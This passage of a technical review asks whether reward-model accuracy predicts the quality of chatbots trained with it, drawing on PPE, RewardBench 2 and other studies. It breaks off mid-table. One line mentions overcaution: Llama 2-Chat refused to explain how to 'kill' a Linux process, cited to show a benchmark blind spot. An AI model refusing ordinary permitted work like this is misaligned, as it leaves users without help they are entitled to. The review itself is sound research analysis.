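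The near ties on the first two tasks are weaker evidence against the Llama 2 claim than they seem. If a reward model's errors are normal and independent of quality, its gain at a given KL divergence is proportional to ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2)), where a is its accuracy. For summaries, ρ is 0.80 with human labels and 0.69 with AI labels, so the AI-label policy should achieve about 87% of the human-label policy's gain. Since the human-label policy had a 73% win rate, the AI-label policy should have won about 70% of the time, and it won 71%. For helpful dialogue, the predicted win rate is 60% and the result was 63%. This calculation assumes that the human labels are correct and that both policies had the same KL divergence. Still, it shows that a sizeable accuracy gap can produce a win-rate difference of only three or four points, which is hard to detect with human raters.

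Harmless dialogue is a clearer exception. The AI-label policy's 12-point advantage was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the ratings. But the reward models' accuracies differed by only 2.4 points, and with about 2,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. The AI-label reward model may therefore not have been much worse even at predicting human labels.

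The accuracy test also favoured the human-label reward model, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same dataset. The model could gain accuracy by learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. The *SEAL* audit found many doubtful labels in Anthropic's hh-rlhf, the source of these dialogue pairs. The accuracy test also measured whether the model could pick the safer of two answers, while the final raters judged whether each answer was harmless.

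### Two labelling prompts that finished in reverse order

Lee and colleagues also compared two prompts for labeling summaries with PaLM 2 L. In the basic prompt, they asked only which summary was better. In the detailed prompt, they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing. On pairs where human annotators felt confident, the model's labels matched theirs 76.1% of the time with the basic prompt and 78.0% with the detailed one.

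The reward models trained on these labels ranked in the opposite order, with 77.9% accuracy for the basic prompt and 74.2% for the detailed one. After reinforcement learning, people still preferred summaries from the detailed-prompt policy 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues concluded that accuracy correlates with a reward model's usefulness but may not accurately reflect it.

Their other summarisation results put this reversal in context. They estimated what the win rates would have been if both policies had written summaries of the same length:

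| Source of labels | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against starting policy | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L, basic prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt (main comparison) | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt (prompt comparison) | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The detailed prompt's win rate was 71% in one comparison and 67% in another. This four-point gap is as large as the gap between the two prompts' win rates, 63% and 67%. After adjusting for length, all the win rates lie between 59% and 63%, even though the reward models' accuracies span 13 points. The adjustment also shrinks the direct preference for the detailed-prompt policy from 59% to 55%.

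The 59% was significantly different from 50%, so random variation in the votes probably does not explain the reversal. But the experiment compared only two policies, and another training run might have given a different result. The way the team chose the final policies may also have hidden some of the harm from a bad reward model. From each run, they took four checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) with high rewards, had a language model compare their answers with the starting policy's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. These checks could have removed policies that had exploited their reward model.

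The policies still had room to improve. In another experiment, PaLM 2 XS rated each summary from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a reward model built from PaLM 2 XS labels. The figure was 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the separate reward model became stale as the policy's summaries changed. If so, testing the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of summaries would miss some of this decline.

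### Larger reward models and more data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared four reward models by using each to train the same chatbot, Tülu 2 13B. Two of the reward models had 13 billion parameters and two had 70 billion. At each size, one was trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,908 pairs with GPT-4 ratings, and the other on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs.

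The team measured accuracy on RewardBench and tested each reward model in best-of-16 and PPO. The PPO average covers 11 benchmarks, and the best-of-16 average covers a smaller set, so the two are not directly comparable. The team also repeated PPO with more mathematics and coding prompts:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | PPO average, extra maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
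| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Before this training, the chatbot averaged 56.8 on the full set of benchmarks, so every reward model helped. But the most accurate one gave the smallest PPO gain, and the least accurate gave the second largest. The three more accurate reward models all did better than the least accurate one in best-of-16, so their extra accuracy was of some use.

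The four PPO averages differ by at most 1.2 points, so noise is a serious concern. The UltraFeedback set-up with the 13-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.2 in the main results but 61.7 in another table. The Spearman correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the PPO average is −0.8, but if the four reward models were ranked at random, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur a third of the time.

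However, noise alone probably does not explain the order, because the four reward models finished in the same order when the team changed the PPO prompts. The chance of that happening at random is 1 in 24. Something about these reward models seems to have mattered, but four are too few to show that accuracy itself was harmful.

The training data may explain this. When the team trained reward models on single datasets and used them in PPO, the average score was 62.2 with UltraFeedback, 58.7 with Nectar, 57.9 with hh-rlhf and 57.3 with StackExchange. The mix contained all four, so it probably taught the smaller reward model more of what RewardBench tests while diluting UltraFeedback, the most useful data for this chatbot.

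The accuracy test also counted improvements that the chatbot hardly needed. The 13-billion-parameter mix model led the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model by 6.2 points on RewardBench. About 4.9 of those points came from the safety section, but the chatbot already scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks before PPO. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) further supports this explanation, as it found that accuracy on the prompts used for policy training predicted improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

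### Where the gains carried over

The clearest gain was in mathematics. PPO with the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model raised the chatbot's accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 53%, and the larger one raised it to 58%. For a Llama 3 chatbot, replacing an 8-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model with the 70-billion-parameter one raised the benchmark average from 64.9 to 65.8 and the reasoning score from 57.0 to 60.8.

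The larger mix model was even better at choosing mathematical answers. When it picked the best of 16 answers to each GSM8K question, 67.5% of its picks were correct. But a chatbot trained with this model, using PPO on UltraFeedback's general prompts, answered only 51.5% correctly. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from the GSM8K training set instead, both larger reward models led to substantial gains, and the best chatbot reached 62%.

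This is evidence that the training prompts did not match the final tests, and it shows that mathematics results could still improve. The overall average is less clear because it includes factual knowledge, which preference training barely changed, and safety, where the chatbot had little room to improve. RewardBench 2 later reported that PPO results leveled off across many reward models.

The experiment also varied the KL penalty along with the reward model. Based on pilot tests, the team used a penalty of 0.05 with the smaller reward models and 0.0325 with the larger ones. Weakening the penalty sharply reduced the chatbot's overall performance with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, but not with the larger one. A better reward model may therefore help by tolerating more optimisation, an advantage that a single accuracy figure does not measure.

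Biased judges cannot explain the math results, because GSM8K answers are scored on the final number. They could affect AlpacaEval 2, because GPT-4 both chooses between answers there and supplied UltraFeedback's ratings. With a weaker KL penalty, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose while GSM8K accuracy fell. In a longer run with the larger UltraFeedback model, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving for three passes through the prompts, while GSM8K peaked after one pass and IFEval after half a pass. Which policy is better therefore depends partly on the test and on when training stops.

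### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the information needed to answer them. The policies were small, medium and large versions of T5, an older family of language models. The reward models used Longformer, a network designed for long texts.

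The team varied accuracy by changing how long the reward models trained:

| Task | Training steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% |

Chen and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and scored the answers with three other reward models. In all three tasks, the best policy was trained with a moderately accurate reward model. They report the same trend for all three sizes of T5 and suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting.

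*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), which introduced QA-FEEDBACK, describes relevance and factuality reward models that classify parts of an answer as correct or faulty. Only the completeness model learns from pairs of answers. Accuracy on the relevance and factuality tasks is therefore not ranking accuracy, so those results do not directly test the Llama 2 claim.

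Some of the factuality reward models in Chen and colleagues' range may have been no more accurate than a model that always answered "no error". In the original training data, 3,411 sentences had no error and 1,600 had a factual error, so such a model would be 68% accurate on test data with the same proportions.

### Whether overfitting could explain the paradox

Accuracy rose with training time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Chen and colleagues followed the original project's recommended settings. If they also kept its batch size, the longest-trained reward models made about 24 passes over their data for relevance, 11 for factuality and 20 for completeness. Ivison and colleagues trained their reward models for one pass, and Lee and colleagues for two or three.

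Overfitting is therefore plausible, even though the longer-trained reward models did better on held-out answers. Those answers resembled the training answers, whereas PPO gradually changed what the policy wrote. A reward model could have learned details that helped on familiar answers but misled it on new ones. Testing the reward models on answers from the trained policies would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues left tests on unfamiliar data to future work.

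Overconfidence is a less likely explanation for relevance and factuality. In the listed settings, each part of an answer received a fixed reward of 0.3 or −0.3 for relevance and 0.5 or −0.5 for factuality, so a more confident classifier would give the same reward unless its classification changed. The completeness model gave continuous scores, so longer training could also have changed the strength of its reward. The settings list only one mean and one standard deviation for adjusting those scores. If the team used the same values for every version of the model, the adjustment would not have removed this difference.

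Chen and colleagues also examined the rewards during training but found no consistent pattern. Scores from the best reward model varied more than those from the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. They were higher on average for relevance and factuality, but lower for completeness. These differences might matter within each task, but they do not show a general advantage of moderate accuracy.

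### Problems with the judges and the comparison

Chen and colleagues call their judges independent, highly accurate reward models. The reported accuracies are 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. These match the accuracies of the original QA-FEEDBACK reward models to the last decimal place, so the judges were almost certainly those same models. The judges had the same architecture as the reward models under test and were trained on the same dataset.

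A relevance judge that is wrong 30% of the time makes differences between policies look smaller than they are, just as noisy human labels shrink differences in measured accuracy. If the judge is equally likely to misjudge relevant and irrelevant passages, a true 10-point improvement in the share of relevant passages appears as only 3.9 points. If the errors are not random, a policy could also improve its score by producing text that the judge mistakenly accepts.

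The similarity between the judges and the tested reward models does not easily explain the paradox, though. The judges should agree most with the longest-trained reward models, and so favour the policies trained with them. They instead favoured policies trained with less-trained reward models, which suggests either a real problem in the training or noise. No human raters checked which policy was better.

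Judging a policy on one quality can also be misleading, because the policy with the best completeness score may give worse answers overall. In an experiment in the original QA-FEEDBACK project, removing the relevance reward led the policy to copy long stretches of the passages. This raised its completeness score from 0.266 to 0.742 but lowered its relevance score from 0.516 to 0.249.

Chance is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues list one random seed, present the main results as surface plots, and highlight the best-performing combinations. If they had compared ten reward models and accuracy had no effect, the most accurate one would have come first only 10% of the time. A peak somewhere in the middle is therefore weak evidence without repeated runs. Similar results across three policy sizes make pure chance less likely, but those results aren't independent if all three policies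 used the same reward models. A ceiling on quality could explain why extra accuracy stopped helping, but not why it made the policy worse.

### Later tests of noisy and incorrect rewards

Later researchers have often cited such results without repeating the experiments. Razin and colleagues, for example, used them as a starting point for a theory based on reward variance. Other experiments have tested the broader idea that less accurate rewards can be better, and their results have mostly gone against it.

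*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared a reward model trained on clean preference labels with one trained after flipping 30% of the labels. Another reward model judged the resulting policies. The policy trained with the clean-label reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the noisy-label policy. The noisy-label policy also moved further from its starting point, and its judged quality declined late in training. Because this experiment reduced label quality instead of stopping the reward model's training early, it fits the view that Chen and colleagues' result had more to do with training length than with accuracy, although it does not test this directly.

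Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, used problems with checkable answers, which removes doubts about the judge. They trained two models with correct, random or deliberately incorrect rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a mathematics test, and SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles:

| Reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
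|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards gave the best result in all four cases. Random and incorrect rewards still improved Qwen's mathematics considerably. Wu and colleagues found that such gains mostly occurred when the model could already solve many of the problems if given several attempts. Qwen may have seen some of the MATH500 questions before, but incorrect rewards also raised its score on unfamiliar symbol puzzles from 27.2% to 60.8%. Correct rewards raised it to 82.4%.

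A policy can therefore improve a good deal under a reward that contains little or no correct information, so it is risky to judge a reward model only by whether its policy beats the starting point. All the summarisation policies in Lee and colleagues' experiments beat theirs. Differences between reward models should be easier to see on tasks the policy cannot yet do. Wu and colleagues did not test a range of intermediate accuracies, so their results do not rule out a peak like the one Chen and colleagues reported.

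## Nine reward models tested by chatbot users

In October 2024, Frick, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley published *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which tested how ranking accuracy relates to chatbot quality. They trained nine chatbots that differed only in the reward model used to label their training data, and had visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the answers. They then checked which of the reward models' test scores had predicted the votes. The resulting benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

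### The experiment

The team picked nine popular general-purpose reward models, with 7 to 340 billion parameters, that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Of these, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena users, 500 from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

Each reward model scored all 16 answers to a prompt. The answer it scored highest became the preferred one in a DPO pair, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The team used the same random ranks for all nine reward models, then trained a copy of the same Llama chatbot on each reward model's 8,000 pairs. With 64 pairs per update, one pass over the data takes only 125 updates.

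From 10 to 16 September 2024, the nine trained chatbots competed on Chatbot Arena against each other and three unmodified Llama models. Visitors learned the models' names only after voting. The team collected 12,190 votes from an estimated 6,120 people, at least half of whom voted just once. It then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into Arena scores.

| Reward model | Accuracy on user votes | Agreement with users' ranking of 20 chatbots | Arena score of trained chatbot (95% interval) | Score adjusted for style |
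|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 (1206–1226) | 1209 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 (1199–1219) | 1203 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 (1194–1212) | 1201 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 (1191–1209) | 1197 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 (1181–1198) | 1185 |
| *None (starting chatbot)* | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) | 1177 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 (1166–1185) | 1171 |
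| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 (1163–1182) | 1170 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 (1163–1182) | 1170 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 (1163–1180) | 1170 |

The best chatbot scored 38 points higher than the starting one, which corresponds to winning about 55% of their direct comparisons. Four chatbots have intervals entirely above that of the starting chatbot. Another four scored below it, but the differences are so small that these chatbots may not have got worse. The largest reward model, Nemotron, produced the lowest-scoring chatbot.

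### Accuracy was the best predictor

The accuracy column is based on Arena users' earlier comparisons of 16,038 pairs of answers by 20 well-known chatbots. Of the seven measures Frick and colleagues calculated on these pairs, accuracy predicted the new votes best. The figures in the table give a Pearson correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and Arena score. Excluding one tie, the more accurate of two reward models produced the higher-scoring chatbot in 27 of 35 comparisons (77%). Results with simulated judges were similar, at about 83% for best-of-N and 73% for PPO.

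The effect is small, however. A straight line fitted to the nine results rises by about 4 Arena points for each percentage point of accuracy. Two reward models that differ by 5 percentage points would produce chatbots about 20 Arena points apart, and the higher-rated chatbot would win about 53% of the time. This is consistent with the near ties that Lee and colleagues observed.

One clear exception is Skywork Llama, which ranked third in accuracy. Its chatbot scored 24 points lower than the one trained with OffsetBias, which ranked eighth in accuracy. The intervals for the two scores do not overlap, so noise in the votes is unlikely to explain the gap.

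PPE also has a second set of tests, which check whether a reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones. They use 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, and for each prompt one of four chatbots wrote all 32 answers. Average accuracy on these tests has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores. Mathematics was the single subject that best predicted those scores. Frick and colleagues suggest that correctness predicts votes less well because people do not always prefer the correct answer.

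RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores, so a developer choosing among these nine reward models by RewardBench score would have been misled. The team had deliberately picked models that did well on RewardBench, so the benchmark may still separate good reward models from bad ones.

### Ranking answers and ranking chatbots

The third column of the table shows the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the 20 chatbots in the test data, one from the reward model's scores and one from users' votes. The values are high, but they are almost no help in predicting which reward model will train the best chatbot, since their correlation with the Arena scores is about −0.05. Skywork Gemma, the most accurate at ranking the 20 chatbots, was the least accurate at ranking individual answers, and training with it brought no improvement.

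Suppose, for example, that users prefer chatbot A's answer to chatbot B's 60% of the time. One reward model always scores A's answer higher because of its writing style. It matches 60% of the votes and puts the two chatbots in the right order. A second reward model's scores don't depend on who wrote the answers, and it matches the vote 60% of the time whichever chatbot the user preferred. It scores A's answer higher in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the pairs. PPE has on average about 84 pairs for each two chatbots, and with that many pairs the second reward model would put A and B in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

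In DPO, however, all 16 answers to a prompt came from the same chatbot. The first reward model could not use differences in authorship, so its labels would be no better than chance. The second would still be right 60% of the time if its skill carries over to these answers. Both had the same accuracy on the original pairs, so accuracy can also hide this problem, though less badly than a ranking of whole chatbots does.

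Averaging also contributes, because a reward model that favours better answers only slightly will make many mistakes on single pairs, but these largely cancel out over the 1,600 or so pairs in which each chatbot appears. Training doesn't remove them in the same way, because each mistaken label pushes the policy towards a worse answer to that prompt. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the team's summary of PPE, therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished chatbots.

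Machine translation researchers have long made the same distinction when testing automatic metrics. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) describes a system-level test, which checks whether a metric ranks whole translation systems correctly, and a segment-level test, which checks whether it ranks individual outputs correctly. A metric can do well on one and badly on the other. Gehrmann argues that developers should choose the test that matches the use, and that the segment-level test suits DPO because DPO learns from the contrast between two answers.

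In July 2026, Arena reported that its own reward model, trained on millions of votes, could rank newly released chatbots almost exactly as people later did, with a correlation above 0.98. It also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than leading language models used as judges. The system-level correlation would be a poor basis for deciding whether to train a chatbot with the model, and its accuracy on individual votes would be a better one.

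### Scoring a reward model by its weakest category

Frick and colleagues also tested ways to combine accuracy across six overlapping categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs with similar answers. They rescaled the scores in each category to the same mean and spread, then compared summaries ranging from a reward model's worst category to its best. Summaries near the low end of this range predicted the Arena scores better than the average did, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80.

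Nemotron tied for third of the nine reward models in instruction following, with 61.9% accuracy, but was second to last in coding, with 57.9%, and its chatbot finished last. A good average across tasks would have hidden its low accuracy in coding.

The team explains this result by saying that a chatbot can exploit any weak area of its reward model during training. That is more convincing for PPO than for this experiment, where the pairs were fixed in advance. A simpler possibility is that the reward model mislabeled many pairs in a weak category, and this harm outweighed the benefit of slightly better labels elsewhere.

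The improvement is also small. The paper's headline correlation for PPE is 0.77, and nine reward models are far too few to distinguish 0.77 from 0.80. The same pattern appeared for every measure except one, but all the comparisons use the same nine Arena scores. Gehrmann takes the result as a reason to design leaderboards to reveal shortcomings. That seems sensible even if the exact figure is wrong, because checking the weakest category takes no extra work.

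### How far it supports the Llama 2 claim

This experiment provides the strongest evidence for the Llama 2 claim among those with human judges. It compared nine chatbots that differed only in their reward model, which Touvron and colleagues never did. All nine had the same starting chatbot, prompts, candidate answers and training settings, and thousands of ordinary users judged the results without knowing what they were comparing.

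The design also met most of the conditions the claim depends on. Arena users supplied the accuracy test and most of the training prompts, and they judged the final chatbots, so the test measured how well a reward model predicted the preferences that decided the outcome. The starting chatbot wrote the candidate answers. DPO used only the order of the scores, and training was short.

With only nine reward models, chance can strongly affect a correlation. *RSI Arena* (2026), a later study that also used blind votes, notes that with ten models a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With nine, the threshold for a Pearson correlation is about 0.67, so 0.71 is barely significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Frick and colleagues also examined dozens of combinations of measures and categories, and the highest of many noisy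 correlations tends to overstate the true relationship. They had no second group of reward models to check the combination they chose.

Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene reward models, which ranked first and second on both accuracy and Arena score. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of PPE's authors had also helped develop Athene. Blind voting rules out favouritism by the voters, but Athene may have had another advantage, such as training data that suited Arena's users, that raised both its accuracy and the quality of its labels. Accuracy would then still have been a useful guide to chatbot quality in this test, but the evidence that it works for reward models in general would be weaker.

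Frick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one base model and one training method. They warn that PPO may be more prone to overoptimisation and may require a reward model with different qualities.

### How style affects the votes

PPE includes a baseline that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with 59.8% of users' votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models, but picked the correct answer in only 46% of the correctness pairs. A reward model can therefore gain accuracy on user votes by learning to favour longer answers.

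The results also suggest that voters rewarded something besides ability. The unmodified Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 1228, 50 points more than the 8-billion-parameter version. The best of the trained chatbots closed 38 of those 50 points. Training on 8,000 pairs is unlikely to have given the small chatbot most of the larger one's knowledge and reasoning, so part of the gain probably came from writing answers in a style people liked.

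Chatbot Arena's operators had already studied this. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they adjusted the leaderboard for length and for formatting such as headings and lists, and the ranking changed. Arena describes the method, which adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here β_A and β_B are the chatbots' strengths, z lists the style differences between the two answers, and γ measures how much each difference affects votes. If users tend to vote for longer answers, γ accounts for that effect, so a chatbot no longer gets credit for length alone. Length mattered much more than formatting.

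Frick and colleagues applied this adjustment to the votes in their study. The best chatbot's lead over the starting chatbot fell from 38 to 32 points, and the order of the nine hardly changed. The correlation between accuracy and Arena score fell from 0.71 to 0.66, while the correctness tests predicted the adjusted scores about as well as the original ones. Length and formatting therefore explain only a small part of the gains. The adjustment can't remove the effects of other features that might sway voters, such as a confident or friendly tone.

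Adjusting for length can also take deserved credit away from an answer that is long because it is thorough. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emotional tone. They point out that such analyses are observational, so a positive tone might simply accompany better answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed arena, found that bold type and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. A varied vocabulary could easily be a sign of good writing rather than a bias.

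### What Arena votes measure

Later studies have found that votes reflect ability to some extent. In *RSI Arena*, ten chatbots' progress on benchmarks correlated with their user ratings at 0.73, or 0.72 after adjusting for style. But the typical length of a chatbot's answers predicted its rating about as well, with a correlation of 0.78, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. That share was 57% when the two answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than about seven times as long.

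Votes reflect factual accuracy much less. Arena used automated search agents to check over two million claims from its users' conversations. In July 2026, it reported only a weak positive correlation between a chatbot's factuality and its popularity. An answer full of plausible details can win a vote even if some are wrong, so PPE can't show whether a reward model that predicts votes more accurately makes a chatbot more truthful.

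Developers can also aim for votes directly. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that the leaderboard's operators described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to Arena's data let some companies overfit to the leaderboard. Neither practice affects the comparison between PPE's nine chatbots, which all received the same treatment. The gradual rise in voters' standards described in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) doesn't affect it either, because all the votes came within six days.

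### Later views of PPE

Researchers still use PPE as a standard test, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls it reliable because of its strong correlation with the quality of trained chatbots, but tests of nine reward models with one DPO recipe are not enough to establish this.

Results from reinforcement learning are less encouraging. *R-Align* (2026) describes two language models that scored similarly on PPE's human preference pairs and two other benchmarks. When each served as the reward model for the same Qwen chatbot, one made the chatbot's performance collapse even though the reward kept rising. Malik and colleagues also found that several benchmarks, including PPE, predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly.

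## RewardBench 2: strong prediction for best-of-N, weak prediction for reinforcement learning

The nine chatbots in the PPE experiment were all trained with DPO. In June 2025, Malik and colleagues tested whether accuracy also predicts the results of best-of-N and PPO. Scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted best-of-N results very well. For PPO, the scores were useful only for spotting very bad reward models, and the three highest-scoring reward models produced some of the weakest chatbots.

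### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched *RewardBench*, the first public leaderboard for reward models, in March 2024. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

Many of the prompts came from tests that developers also use on finished chatbots. According to the leaderboard's page on Hugging Face, developers had accidentally trained many of the top reward models on contaminated data, and the leaderboard is now frozen. A reward model could easily pass some sections by judging length alone. In one chat section, the preferred answers averaged 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646. In a section on dangerous requests, the preferred answers were refusals of about 597 characters, and the rejected ones averaged 1,828.

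RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Except in the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The last column shows the scores of Skywork V2 8B, the best reward model in the paper's table, with an average of 84.1:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Skywork V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, some of them planted | 84.6 |
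| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach the wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the chatbot should decline | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are equally right | 81.2 |

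The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Scores on the smaller domains are also noisy. A reward model that gets 40% of the instruction-following prompts right has a standard error of nearly four points on that domain.

In the Safety domain, the right answer always declines the request, at least in part, so a reward model that overrates refusals loses no points. The benchmark would not have detected the fault that made Llama 2-Chat refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process.

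Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, both because the prompts are harder and because the model must pick the right answer from four instead of two. If a reward model's errors are normally distributed and all wrong answers are equally hard to reject, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly will put the right answer first among four only about 78% of the time.

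### The Ties test

Some questions have many right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model should not score "red" far above "blue". One part of the Ties score measures whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The other measures whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

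Suppose two reward models score the same four answers. The advantage is the one used in RLOO, an answer's score minus the mean of the others:

| Answer | Score from model 1 | Advantage | Score from model 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 1.53 | 5 | 3.17 |
| Green | 4.8 | 1.27 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Blue | 4.6 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Brown | 1 | −3.8 | 1 | −2.17 |

Both models rank every right answer above "brown". Model 1 passes both checks because its scores for the right answers differ by at most 0.4 and are at least 3.6 above its score for the wrong one. Model 2 fails the second check because its scores for the right answers differ by up to 3.5, and the lowest is only 0.5 above its score for the wrong one. Training with model 2 would make the chatbot less likely to say "blue", even though that is correct.

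Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this difference, so the Ties test comes closer to what policy gradient training requires. However, it checks only relative gaps, so dividing all of model 1's scores by 1,000 would make the training signal very weak without changing the Ties result. The test also requires a separate score for each answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain because its judges only pick the best of four answers.

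### Best-of-N results

For the best-of-N study, Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT, a chatbot trained with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. It wrote 16 answers to each question in seven test sets: GSM8K, MATH, IFEval, AlpacaEval 2, HumanEval+ for programming, PopQA for factual knowledge and BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning. For each of 113 reward models, they calculated how well the chatbot would have done if it had always given the answer that the reward model scored highest.

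The average result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91. Some were variants of the same recipe, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, but this is still much stronger evidence than nine or ten reward models can give.

The Factuality domain best predicted the overall result. Mathematics scores predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ particularly well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of a test set that measures those skills. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but they also correlated less with results on the other test sets.

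RewardBench 2 deliberately used a fairly weak chatbot. Stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gave so many correct answers that the choice among 16 mattered less, and results on the different test sets no longer correlated with each other. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies when a chatbot's samples often include both right and wrong answers. The relationship is likely to be weaker for a chatbot that already solves most of its tasks.

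### PPO results

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu chatbot with PPO, and averaged the results over nine test sets. The chatbot averaged 54.1 before training, and Tülu 3 8B DPO, a version trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on Tülu data or on Tülu and Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
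| Built on Tülu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their chatbots differ by only 1.2 points. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a chatbot that scored 60.2, and the second lowest produced the best chatbot. The reward model with the highest score of all, 72.6, improved the chatbot by only 0.4 points.

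How well RewardBench 2 seems to predict PPO results depends on which reward models one includes. The published scores give roughly these Pearson correlations:

| Reward models included | Number | With best-of-16 | With PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
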